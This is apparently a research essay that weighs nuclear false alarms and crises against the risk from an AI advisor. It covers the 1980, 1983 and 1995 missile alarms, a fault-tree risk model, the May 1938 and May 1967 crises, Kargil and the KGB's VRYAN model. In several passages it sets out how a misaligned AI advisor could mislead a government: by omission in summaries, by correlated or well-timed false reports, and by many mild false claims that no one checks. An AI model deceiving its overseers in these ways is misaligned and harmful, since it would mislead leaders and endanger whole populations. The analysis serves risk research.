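The 1980 alarms came from a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages that were supposed to show zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated for the US Senate, reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that on 3 June all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. Officers noticed that no satellite or radar had detected a missile, that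 the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and that the posts were seeing different numbers.

Duty officers had also seen many alarms before. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 at which duty officers discussed a possible threat to North America, on top of 3,703 routine ones. Four alarms went on to a more senior "threat assessment conference". None reached the "missile attack conference" that would have brought in the president. After so many false alarms, people learn to expect the next one to be false. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

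But officers still took precautions when they doubted a warning. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructed the 1980 alarms minute by minute on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023). Two minutes after the first false reading on 3 June, the duty controller at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, sent crews to their aircraft to start the engines. A command aircraft later took off in the Pacific. On 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, even though staff already knew that the system was producing errors. Strategic Air Command ended its alert 13 minutes after the other command posts had agreed that there was no attack.

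Strategic Air Command reacted so quickly because its standing instructions told the duty officer to alert the crews on any sign of attack, whether or not the officer believed it. Hart and Goldwater report that the command then changed the rule, so that under most conditions the officer first had to compare NORAD's messages with the sensors. The old rule shows that a warning can set forces moving without anyone in charge believing it. Podvig attributes such rules to the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, which military planners may hold even when presidents are on good terms.

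Podvig also considers how the alarms would have gone if the screen had shown an AI system's assessment instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the system reached its assessment. That is speculation, but it highlights two things that helped the officers in 1980. The false data were obviously odd, and the sensors that contradicted them had no connection with the faulty chip.

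### The calmest alarm and the tensest one

The 1995 false alarm is evidence against the argument that calm makes people disbelieve warnings. American and Norwegian scientists had launched a rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights, and Russian systems misidentified it as a missile. According to the Nuclear Museum, the threat of a military confrontation between the United States and Russia was then at an all-time low. Yet the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used the briefcase for ordering a nuclear launch for the first time. No other Russian leader is known to have activated the briefcase, and Yeltsin is not known to have done so again.

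Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down. R. James Woolsey, who had led the CIA, told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". The case supports the argument because leaders checked the warning and no crisis followed. It also shows that a false warning can reach the person who can order a launch even when relations are good.

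The alarm of September 1983 presents the opposite difficulty. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes it as coming in a period of high political tension. On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile and then four more. In less than five minutes, Petrov judged the report false and told his chain of command.

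Petrov disbelieved a missile warning at a tense time, which seems to contradict the idea that tension makes people believe warnings. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he later explained that a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. His disbelief is compatible with Bayes' rule, because a real attack would be very unlikely to produce a report of five missiles. The report was therefore weak evidence of an attack, and weak evidence should not persuade anyone even when an attack is fairly likely. Petrov's expectations of what an attack would look like seem to have mattered more than how likely one was that autumn. A warning that fitted those expectations would have been harder to dismiss.

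The argument should not rest too heavily on one officer's decision, which Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) describe in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* as largely a guess. Podvig accepts Petrov's account and praises the decision, but in an article on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) he questions whether it literally averted a nuclear war, since others would still have had to act on the alarm.

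These alarms suggest that false warnings fail more because people check them than because times are calm. Only the 1995 alarm clearly came in a calm period, and people dismissed the others too. False warnings occurred even during the Cuban missile crisis, as the National Security Archive notes, and nobody launched in response. In each case, independent sensors or the lack of a plausible attack pattern contradicted the warning within minutes.

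Misleading advice about a rival's intentions would usually be harder to refute than a false missile warning. A missile in flight must appear on radar, so an empty screen is strong evidence that there is no missile, but a plan to attack next month may leave no trace, and an official who finds none may conclude that the rival is hiding it well. But leaders would have weeks to check such a report, while Petrov had minutes.

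### A model of launches in calm and in crisis

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the danger that the United States or Russia would launch nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm, in calm periods as well as in crises. They built a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the events that would have to combine to cause it. Engineers use fault trees for nuclear power plants.

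The tree has one branch for periods of low tension and another for crises. In low tension, a launch requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, officers who pass it up to national leaders, and leaders who decide to launch. The crisis branch contains the same steps, but more alarms can set them off, because a minor alarm that operators cannot explain in time may count as a serious one. Minor alarms are far more common. The American data from 1977 to 1983 show between 43 and 255 of them a year, and at most two serious ones.

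Barrett and colleagues did not know most of the probabilities, so they gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. They compared two cases. In "Danger Calm", leaders might launch during low tension. In "Safe Calm", they would believe a warning only in a crisis, which is close to the argument that warnings fail in quiet times. Their June 2013 preprint gives these results:

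| Yearly chance of a launch on a false alarm | Danger Calm | Safe Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 percent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Going by the mean values, about half the risk in the Danger Calm case comes from quiet periods, but an hour of calm is still much safer than an hour of crisis. The model's average chance of a crisis is about 2.7 percent a year, and its average crisis lasts about three weeks, which works out to roughly 14 hours of crisis a year. If those 14 hours carry as much risk as the rest of the year, an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm.

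The figure of one half depends heavily on a guess about leaders. In their published *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) set out what they assumed about a president who receives a high-level false alarm. For calm periods they had one case to go on, Yeltsin's in 1995, and Yeltsin had not launched. Their statistical method starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then adjusts for the evidence. After one case without a launch, the probability p that a leader would launch has the density

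f(p) = 2(1 − p)

which averages one in three. For a crisis they had no cases, so the average stayed at one in two. In other words, the model assumes that a president in a quiet year who received a convincing false alarm would, on average, start a nuclear war one time in three.

That seems much too high. If the figure were 1 in 100, the risk from quiet periods would fall to about a thirtieth of the model's estimate, and nearly all the danger would lie in crises. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's limits may be most obvious here, and that some of their inputs are probably too high. They also leave out many ways a war could start, and including those would raise the total. A wider review, *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, concludes that assessments of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition.

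The model is therefore weak evidence that quiet periods account for half the danger. The Safe Calm case is not evidence that they are safe either, because Barrett and colleagues assumed its zero chance of a launch rather than deriving it from the alarm data.

In the model, the risk also depends heavily on how much time there is to check an alarm. Operators need three and a half minutes to resolve a minor alarm, by the model's central estimate, while a missile from a nearby submarine could leave leaders with almost no time to decide. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk in the Danger Calm case would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent.

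### What the model leaves out

Two of the model's assumptions limit what we can learn from it about an AI advisor. Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as random, unrelated events. That fits a faulty chip, but a misaligned advisor might produce false reports that agree with one another or come at an especially bad time. They also treat the chance of a crisis as an outside input, which rules out a manufactured crisis, because a false alarm in the model can lead to a launch during a crisis but can never cause one.

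Two later papers are more open to the possibility. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and list 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. Some of the 14 start with a deliberate first strike, and others with a strike that the attacker wrongly believes is retaliation. They did not estimate probabilities, because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war and the numbers would require too much guesswork. But they observe that a false alarm or similar incident can create "one-sided tensions". The argument that calm protects leaders treats tension only as a condition that makes them believe false warnings, but on this account false warnings can also cause tension.

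In *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a 2016 paper for RAND, Barrett made a small change to the fault tree so that the dangerous branch applies when there is a "perceived" crisis. Barrett cites Able Archer as a case in which only one side perceived a crisis. Under Barrett's wording, an advisor that convinced one government that a crisis had begun would put the next false alarm on the dangerous branch, even if the rival had noticed nothing.

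## Crises made by false reports or a small circle: 1938, 1967 and 1999

Unlike a false missile alarm, a false report that a rival is massing troops can go uncorrected for days, and governments can act on it in the meantime. Czechoslovakia in May 1938 and Egypt in May 1967 both moved their armies after hearing that an enemy was gathering forces to attack, and both reports were probably or certainly wrong. The 1999 crisis began instead when a few Pakistani generals sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir while their prime minister was making peace with India.

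The crises of 1938, 1967 and 1999 are the closest precedents for an AI advisor that misleads a government about a rival, but people did the misleading in all three, and no country had nuclear weapons in 1938.

### May 1938: the German divisions

Germany annexed Austria (the Anschluss) in March 1938, and Czechoslovakia was the obvious next target. More than three million German speakers lived in its border regions, the Sudetenland, and most of them supported Konrad Henlein's Sudeten German Party. Relations between Germany and Czechoslovakia then seemed to improve a little. Angela Hermann's *Vom „Anschluß“ Österreichs zur Maikrise* (2011), a study based on the diaries of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, finds that the German press toned down its attacks on Prague until well into May. In private, however, Hitler and Henlein had agreed on 28 March that the party should always demand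 more than Prague could grant. On 21 April, Hitler and General Wilhelm Keitel discussed specific plans for an attack, according to the Nuremberg trial transcript published by Harvard Law School.

Around 19 May 1938, Czechoslovak intelligence officers reported that German troops were gathering near the border. On the evening of 20 May, the cabinet called up one class of reservists and five classes of specialists. Time's *Second Sarajevo*, written that week, put the reservists at 70,000 and the whole force facing Germany at about 400,000. Czech police then shot dead two Sudeten Germans who had failed to stop their motorcycle near the town of Cheb. Britain and France warned Germany not to attack, and the British ambassador in Berlin ordered a special train to stand ready for the families of British residents.

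The German foreign ministry called the reports false on the day of the mobilisation, and the high command said its troops in Silesia and Lower Austria were only on peacetime exercises. Prague had good reason to discount these denials. In March, Hermann Göring had given the Czechoslovak minister in Berlin his word of honour that Germany had no hostile intentions, and within days the German foreign ministry was telling other governments that the promise had applied only to the march into Austria. Better evidence came from British military attachés, who drove through the border districts over the weekend and found no troop concentrations. The alarm was over by 23 May, three days after the mobilisation.

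As in the missile alarms, people checked a warning and nobody fired. But the mobilisation had really happened, and Hitler had to respond to it. The diary of General Alfred Jodl, a senior planner, records that Hitler had been in no hurry over Czechoslovakia because Germany had to absorb Austria first. The mobilisation made Germany look as though it had backed down, and Hitler was not willing to lose prestige that way again. An American prosecutor read the entry to the Nuremberg court (proceedings reproduced by the French history website PHDN, 1945). On 30 May, Hitler signed a new directive for the invasion, which opened with his "unalterable decision to smash Czechoslovakia by military action in the near future". The forces were to be ready by 1 October.

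The directive expanded a draft that Keitel had sent Hitler on 20 May, before the cabinet in Prague had met. That draft had disclaimed any intention of attacking in the near future without provocation, so within ten days the German plan had moved much closer to what the false reports had described. The reports that German divisions were massing on the border in May were still false, but anyone who still expected an attack was now right.

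It is uncertain how much of that change the May alarm caused, but it probably hardened and hastened a plan that Hitler already had. Jodl insisted that the Czechs had mobilised without the slightest cause, and Hitler later told the Reichstag that an "intolerable provocation" had forced the decision, but both had an interest in blaming Prague. Goebbels had written as early as 7 March that Hitler welcomed Czech stubbornness because the country would be torn apart all the more surely one day. Krämer (2014), in *Hitlers Kriegskurs, Appeasement und die „Maikrise“ 1938*, the longest recent study, calls the episode a "staged" hour of decision in the title of the chapter on Hitler. The decision was also not quite final. In a further draft of 18 June, which PHDN also reproduces, Hitler would attack only if firmly convinced that France and Britain would stay out.

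The false reports also may not have been the only reason for the mobilisation. The Czechoslovak general staff gave the German military attaché three explanations: an exercise, the restoration of order in the border districts and protection against a German attack. Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that Prague gave London the first two. *Příčiny, průběh a důsledky částečné mobilizace Československa v květnu 1938* (Adamec, 2015) lists the unrest expected around the local elections of 22 May among the reasons for calling up troops. A government that has several reasons to take a precaution is easier to persuade with any one report.

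When the attack did not come, few people concluded that the warning had been wrong. The *Daily Telegraph*'s Prague correspondent, quoted in a New Zealand newspaper (Papers Past, *Danger Still Remains*), wrote that Germany had undoubtedly been planning another weekend coup and that Czech firmness had deterred it. Time's observers reached much the same conclusion. The German press accused Britain and France of having manufactured the crisis, according to Papers Past's *Czech Crisis*. Each side could interpret the quiet weekend to fit what it already believed. A misleading advisor might benefit in the same way. If leaders take precautions against an invented attack and no attack follows, the advisor may appear to have saved them.

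### Who planted the reports, if anybody did

Historians have studied the origin of the reports since at least *The May Crisis, 1938* (Weinberg, 1957), and they still disagree. Suspicion often fell on Paul Thümmel, a German intelligence officer who spied for the Czechs. Igor Lukes, a historian at Boston University, argued in a 1996 book that Thümmel could not have supplied the information. Lukes suggested that it might have come from a Soviet source hoping to start a war between Germany and the Western powers. This was speculation, and in the subtitle of an article from the same year, *The Czechoslovak partial mobilization in may 1938* (Lukes, 1996), he described the mystery as only "(almost) solved".

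The Soviet theory has a plausible motive. Lukes, in *Stalinova politika do Češkoslovaške v letih 1938-1939*, concludes from archive material that the Kremlin hoped to see Britain and France drawn into a conflict with Germany while keeping its own freedom of action. But several governments stood to gain from an alarm that May, and having a motive does not show that a government acted on it. Krämer titles the chapter on the troop reports "constructed attack scenario", which implies that somebody assembled the picture of an attack.

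It is also possible that nobody planted anything. Angela Hermann notes that most historians think there were no threatening troop movements, but a minority disagree. Units were certainly travelling between Germany and newly annexed Austria, and a senior German diplomat seems to have admitted later that some troops had moved near the border for camp exercises. Ten weeks after the Anschluss, nervous observers could have mistaken these troops for an invasion force.

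Whether a false report was planted or an honest mistake hardly matters at first to the government that receives it, but it matters later because a deceiver can send another.

### May 1967: eleven brigades

Israel and Syria were close to war in the spring of 1967. Syria supported Palestinian raids into Israel and had tried to divert the sources of the Jordan, and Israel had struck back. In an air battle on 7 April, Israel shot down six Syrian planes, two of them over Damascus. On 11 May the head of Israeli military intelligence, General Aharon Yariv, told reporters that if the raids continued, Israel would take limited action, either to topple the Syrian government or to make Egypt restrain it.

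Relations between Egypt and Israel were much quieter. United Nations troops had separated them in Sinai for a decade, and a large part of the Egyptian army was fighting in Yemen. Egypt had signed a defence pact with Syria in November 1966, but Yariv reportedly dismissed it as a promise of moral support only. According to Siman-Tov and Even, in *The Six Day War*, Israeli intelligence had expected no war with the Arab states before 1970, and the pact did not change this view.

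On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing around 11 brigades to attack Syria. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* traces the message through at least three channels. Soviet officials told Anwar Sadat, the speaker of the Egyptian parliament, as he passed through Moscow, and told Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry in Cairo. President Gamal Abdel Nasser therefore received the same claim from three parts of the Egyptian state, which may have looked like confirmation even though all three reports came from the Soviet government. Real Israeli threats also made the claim more believable. Yariv later thought that the false picture rested on the Soviet report, Israel's public warnings to Syria, and what Syria and Egypt were telling each other.

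Several people quickly checked the report. Nasser sent the Egyptian chief of staff, General Mohamed Fawzi, to Damascus on 14 May. Fawzi wrote in his memoirs that he found no evidence of Israeli troop concentrations, and that Syrian aerial photographs from the previous two days showed nothing unusual. He told the high command in Cairo, which showed little interest, and he began to suspect that the reported brigades were not the main reason for the mobilisation. On 19 May the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, reported that UN observers had confirmed there was no build-up on either side of the Israeli–Syrian line. The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, had also invited the Soviet ambassador to see the border, but the ambassador declined.

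Egypt went ahead anyway. Its troops began entering Sinai on 14 May, the day Fawzi left for Damascus. The UN force withdrew at Egypt's demand, and on 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The Israeli army and public regarded the closure as a declaration of war. Jordan joined the Egyptian side on 30 May. Israeli intelligence argued that each day of delay reduced Israel's chances of controlling the air, and on 4 June the cabinet voted to attack. Israel struck the next morning, 23 days after the Soviet warning.

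The false report of 11 brigades led Egypt to send troops into Sinai. After that, the report hardly mattered, because each side was reacting to what the other was actually doing. Israel was responding to a visible Egyptian army, and later to a blockade.

Yariv explained why Israel was surprised. Israeli intelligence heard that Syria was warning Egypt of an Israeli build-up, but Yariv knew that Israel had no such plan, and similar false reports had come before, so the Israelis "did not get excited". Siman-Tov and Even think this was the mistake, because Israel's analysts reasoned as if Egypt and Syria knew what they knew about Israeli forces. An accused country has the facts to correct a false warning, but in 1967 having those facts made Israel slower to see how alarmed its neighbour might be.

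By 28 May, Yariv was telling the General Staff that he had failed and that this was no longer the Nasser they had known.

### What Moscow wanted

One view is that the Soviet Union meant to start a war. The Israeli researchers Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez made this case most fully in *Foxbats over Dimona* (2007). In their account, Moscow provoked the crisis to draw Israel into striking first, which would give Soviet forces a reason to intervene and destroy Israel's nuclear reactor at Dimona before it could supply a usable arsenal. The other view, which Yariv shared, is that Moscow wanted to protect Syria and lost control of events.

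Elbahtimy defends the second view with Egyptian minutes and interviews from a visit to Moscow between 25 and 28 May. The Egyptian delegation wanted weapons and a show of Soviet support, but the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told it that Egypt had already won politically and militarily and that "what you achieved is enough". A Soviet diplomat took one of the Egyptians aside and begged that Egypt not start a war. Bar-Noi, in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, reaches a similar conclusion from a secret report that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave his party's Central Committee on 20 June 1967. According to that report, Moscow believed Israel was planning to attack Syria and approved of the Egyptian deployment as a deterrent, but Nasser closed the straits without consulting Moscow.

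Neither source is conclusive. Bar-Noi admits that Brezhnev's report sounds apologetic and does not give the source of the information about the Israeli build-up. Soviet allies had just lost a war, and Brezhnev had good reason to blame Nasser. The Egyptian minutes are better evidence, but they show what Soviet leaders wanted in late May, after the straits had been closed, not what someone in Moscow intended on 13 May. Still, a government that wanted war would be unlikely to have pleaded for restraint in private, even with diplomats who had come to ask for arms, so Elbahtimy's account seems more likely.

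If so, Moscow sent a false or careless report to get a limited Egyptian deployment, got it within a day, and could not stop what followed. A misaligned advisor that wanted tension between two states but no war might misjudge the result just as badly, and it could not send an ambassador to try to contain the crisis.

### The nuclear part of the 1967 crisis

The 1967 crisis had a limited and mostly secret nuclear side. Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli nuclear programme, concluded in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) that Israel improvised two nuclear devices in the days before the war. Cohen later published interviews with Yitzhak Yaakov, a senior officer who helped plan the devices' use. Yaakov described a plan to set one off on a mountain in Sinai as a demonstration if the war went disastrously. Two Egyptian flights over the Dimona reactor in May had added to Israeli fears of an attack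 on it.

A state that assembles its first nuclear devices has changed the readiness of its nuclear forces, so this was a nuclear crisis under the definition used here, at least on the Israeli side. It is the only one of the three cases in which nuclear preparations followed a false report about a rival's preparations. The connection is loose, because Israel was preparing for the possible destruction of the state by several Arab armies, and by then Israelis were no longer thinking about the 11 brigades in the false report. The evidence also rests heavily on the memories of a few participants, because Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

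### Kargil: an operation hidden from a prime minister

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, but by February 1999 their relations were the best in years. That month the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, crossed the border by bus to meet Nawaz Sharif in Lahore, and on 21 February they signed a declaration that committed both countries to reducing the risk of nuclear war. The two countries still disputed Kashmir. Their soldiers regularly shelled each other across the Line of Control, which divides the territory, and had been fighting over the Siachen glacier since 1984.

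While the politicians talked, Pakistani soldiers were already moving into the mountains near Kargil, where both armies usually left their highest posts in winter. The army chief, Pervez Musharraf, and three other generals had planned the operation. Troops of Pakistan's Northern Light Infantry occupied heights on the Indian side from which they could fire on the road to Siachen. Pakistan said the troops were Kashmiri fighters acting on their own. Shahid Aziz, a general who then worked in Pakistani military intelligence, later called the operation a four-man show that the planners had kept from most of the army's other commanders.

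What Sharif knew is still disputed. Musharraf maintained that the army had briefed the prime minister on 29 January and 5 February, before Vajpayee's visit. Sharif said he learned what was happening from Vajpayee. The Pakistani journalist Nasim Zehra, in *From Kargil to the Coup* (2018), argues that the first real briefing came on 17 May, when the troops had been in place for weeks, and that the generals did not make clear that Pakistani soldiers had crossed the Line of Control. Sharif may have heard about increased activity in Kashmir early in the year without understanding that the army was seizing Indian positions. If so, the generals misled him mainly by omission, which would also be the easiest method for an AI advisor that decides what goes into a summary.

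India learned of the intrusion from shepherds, who reported strangers on the heights on 3 May. Patrols sent to investigate came under fire. An Indian government inquiry later found that the operation had completely surprised the government, the army and the intelligence agencies. At first, Indian commanders thought they were dealing with a small band of militants. By 26 May they understood enough to begin air strikes, but the government forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control. India also intercepted telephone calls in which Musharraf, who was visiting Beijing, discussed the operation with his chief of staff. The recordings, which India released in June, made it hard for Pakistan to keep claiming that the fighters were independent.

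The nuclear signals came within a month of the shepherds' report. On 31 May, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, was quoted as saying that the country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal to defend its territory. Sharif flew to Washington on 4 July to ask President Bill Clinton for help. Bruce Riedel, the White House aide who took notes at their meeting, wrote in 2002 that American intelligence had evidence of Pakistani preparations to deploy nuclear weapons. Clinton asked Sharif whether he knew about the preparations. Sharif seemed surprised, said that India was probably doing the same, and later denied ordering anything. On the day of the meeting, he agreed to withdraw the troops, 62 days after the first report, and the fighting ended on 26 July. More than 500 Indian soldiers had died, and Pakistani losses are disputed.

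In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf called the story of nuclear preparations preposterous, arguing that Pakistan could not yet deliver a nuclear weapon in the field. Riedel reported what American officials believed, and the underlying intelligence remains secret. Even without that intelligence, Ahmad's statement was a nuclear threat by a senior official. If Riedel is right, the situation was much worse, because the army was hiding changes in nuclear readiness from the head of government during a war.

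### How calm each starting point was

All three pairs of countries were rivals, and none of them was simply calm.

| Crisis | Relations beforehand | Likely without the false report or hidden plan? | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1938 | Tension | A crisis that year, almost certainly | Triggering |
| May 1967 | Tension between Israel and Syria, near-calm between Israel and Egypt | Uncertain | A new crisis made out of tension nearby |
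| Kargil, 1999 | Calm between prime ministers, tension on the Line of Control | Probably not | Manufacture, but by soldiers |

The 1938 case is the easiest to classify because a confrontation already existed. Hitler had told Henlein to make impossible demands, and the high command was already planning an invasion. Without the troop reports there would have been no war scare that weekend, but there would very likely have been a crisis over the Sudetenland by the autumn. The case therefore fits the view that advice needs an existing confrontation. However, the false alarm made the real danger worse after it had passed, though historians who doubt that the weekend changed Hitler's mind would reject this claim.

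The Egyptian case is harder to judge. Israel was threatening Syria in public, and an Israeli raid might have drawn Egypt in during the summer even without the Soviet report. But Egypt had not moved its army after the air battle of 7 April, when Syria asked it to honour the defence pact, and it did so within a day of hearing about the 11 brigades. The Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told a parliamentary committee after the war that he did not know whether the Egyptians had believed the report. Nasser may have wanted a chance to regain prestige in the Arab world and used the report as an excuse. Fawzi's suspicions support this reading, as does the fact that his findings changed nothing.

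The confrontation that led to war was nevertheless new, since Egypt and Israel were not expecting to fight each other in early May, until a false report about a third country led them into war. Lebow would probably call this a spinoff crisis. It is the most useful of the three precedents for an AI advisor because the false report led to a crisis despite the calm between Egypt and Israel, by making an existing danger to an ally look immediate. Relations between the United States and China are also fairly calm, but Taiwan presents a similar danger. A false report that China was about to blockade the island would be easier to believe than one that it was about to attack the United States, and Beijing would see American precautions near Taiwan just as easily.

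The tension over Syria was real and serious, so this still falls short of manufacturing a crisis from calm. But it suggests that calm between two governments gives limited protection when one of them has promised to defend a third party in a tense place.

Kargil is the best evidence that a few people can create a nuclear crisis that would not otherwise have happened. In February 1999 the two prime ministers were not expecting a war, no outside event was pushing them towards one, and there is little reason to think that India and Pakistan would have fought that summer if the generals had not acted. Part of Pakistan's army was preparing an attack, so under a strict definition Pakistan was not calm. But under that definition no conspiracy could ever manufacture a crisis from calm, because the plotters' own preparations would count as the end of it.

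A more serious objection is that Kargil needed soldiers. India responded to real Pakistani troops on its side of the line, not to a false report. Four generals could cause the crisis because they commanded those troops, supplied them through the winter and, if Riedel is right, had access to the missiles. An AI advisor that cannot give orders could have done none of that. It could perhaps have left the operation out of Sharif's briefings, or assured the generals that India would not fight back, as they seem to have believed. Either would have helped a plan that people were already carrying out. Kargil therefore shows that a head of government may know little about a developing crisis, but it does not show that misleading advice can create one without someone prepared to act.

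### False reports that came to nothing

These three cases are famous because crises followed. Historians rarely write at length about false reports that officials checked and rejected, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often false reports succeed.

Footnotes record a few false or unsupported warnings that did not lead to a crisis. At least three of these arose between the hostile German and Czechoslovak governments in the spring of 1938, before their crisis in May. On 16 March the Czechoslovak general staff asked the German military attaché about hostile military measures in Bavaria and Saxony. He denied them, and there was no mobilisation. Ten days later, Henlein and his deputy told Berlin that the Czechs were arming civilians in the German-speaking districts. The German minister in Prague asked the Czechoslovak foreign minister, who denied it, and the German foreign ministry dismissed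 the story as a rumour. Goebbels had already kept it out of the newspapers, partly because he thought it exaggerated and partly because he was busy with the referendum on the Anschluss. At the end of the month a rumour spread through the Sudetenland that German troops would cross the border after 10 April, but it did not cause a crisis either.

Yariv's remark that Israel had seen similar reports before 1967 suggests that there were failures in the Middle East as well, but no one counted them in either place.

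The success rate of false reports depends on how many there have been, and that number is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that rival governments have received 600 serious false reports of each other's preparations since 1938, and that two led to crises. The success rate would then be 1 in 300. With only 20 such reports, it would be 1 in 10. The history of 1938 and 1967 is equally compatible with both rates.

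The same gap weakens the most natural argument on the other side, that calm protects governments because both false reports led to crises only where there was already tension. Tense governments also collect more reports, true and false, because they are looking for them. If nine out of ten false reports reach governments that are already tense, two crises picked at random would both begin in tension 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9), even if calm offered no protection. If only half of them do, the figure falls to 25 percent, and two tense cases would be stronger evidence that calm protects governments. To tell these possibilities apart, historians would need a list of false reports that reached governments in calm years, including those that caused no crisis.

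An AI advisor could also make such reports more frequent. In 1938 and 1967 a false report needed an agent, an embassy or a frightened observer, and each attempt carried some risk of exposure. An advisor that writes assessments every day has many more opportunities, and it could keep most of its false claims too mild for anyone to check. Even a success rate of 1 in 300 would not be reassuring if the attempts took little effort and the failures went unnoticed. But officials might learn to ignore the advisor, as Yariv had learned to ignore talk of an Israeli build-up.

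## The Soviet computer model that warned of a surprise attack

In the mid-1970s the KGB developed a computer model to warn of a surprise American nuclear attack. It was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "sudden nuclear missile attack". Unlike the false reports of 1938 and 1967, which people produced, VRYAN is a precedent for a machine that advises leaders on the danger of nuclear war, and the closest one known. Blank (2021) argues in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War* that the superpowers came close to an accidental war in 1983 largely because the Soviet Union relied on such software. The evidence does not support a claim this strong, because even if Soviet leaders feared an attack that year, nobody has shown how much of the fear came from the computer.

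### How VRYAN scored the danger

Most of what is known about the model comes from the 1990 report of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which drew on informants whose identities are mostly still secret. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer. The Politburo approved the idea, and the model was running by the end of the 1970s.

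VRYAN compared the overall strength of the Soviet Union with that of the United States. Military and economic specialists built a database of about 40,000 weighted items, covering the kinds of factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, and the Politburo received the results every month.

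| Soviet score (United States = 100) | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score reached by 1984 |
| 40 | The danger line |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. A partly censored passage in the report adds that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of crossing that threshold. It is hard to know how seriously to take this, since the Board found no sign that the armed forces had tied their plans to the model, or that the Politburo had planned what to do at any particular score.

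The KGB used the score, which measured strength, to judge American intentions. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively stronger. If American power grew by a third while Soviet power stayed the same, the Soviet score would fall from 60 to 45, whether or not anyone in Washington had considered an attack. The model could therefore be right about the balance of power and still give leaders a false warning.

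Soviet leaders had some reason to believe the model. Nearly all of them had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a model that put numbers on a confusing situation appealed to them. Soviet forces were also vulnerable to a surprise attack. American analysts who later ran similar simulations estimated that, after one, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads it needed to meet its wartime objectives.

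### The search for warning signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of senior officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. The KGB made warning of such a strike its top priority abroad. The resulting programme, RYaN, had almost the same name as the model, and many documents do not distinguish the two. But the programme relied on officers in Western capitals, who looked for signs of war preparations and reported them to Moscow. Andropov gave the unit that wrote their instructions only until November, although its staff asked for more time. Some KGB officers thought the hurry had produced poor instructions.

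In February 1983 Moscow sent its officers in London and other NATO capitals a permanent assignment to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. They had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published a KGB catalogue of 292 indicators, dated November 1984, from the archives of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. The signs included unusually full car parks at the White House, officials suddenly leaving dinners, large blood drives and the mass slaughter of livestock.

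Officers had to report alarming signs even if they doubted them. In London, none of the political officers who worked on RYaN believed an attack was near, and two complained to their chief, but the reports continued. In March 1984 the London office found a story about a cruise missile exercise in a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB offices abroad did not usually name their sources, so analysts in Moscow could not easily tell that the report came from a newspaper. They praised another report, about a local campaign for blood donors, as especially interesting.

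The Board described this as a self-reinforcing cycle. Worried leaders demanded reports, officers picked out whatever matched the list, and the reports made the leaders more worried, so they demanded more.

A list this long would produce alarming reports even if every officer were honest and careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 292 signs had a 2 percent chance of appearing in a peaceful month for some ordinary reason, independently of the others. About six would appear in an average month, and a month with none would occur about once every thirty years. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three authors, notes that the documents do not show how many signs the KGB would have taken as proof of a coming attack. An AI system using such a list could produce the same alarming reports without being misaligned.

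### From détente to November 1983

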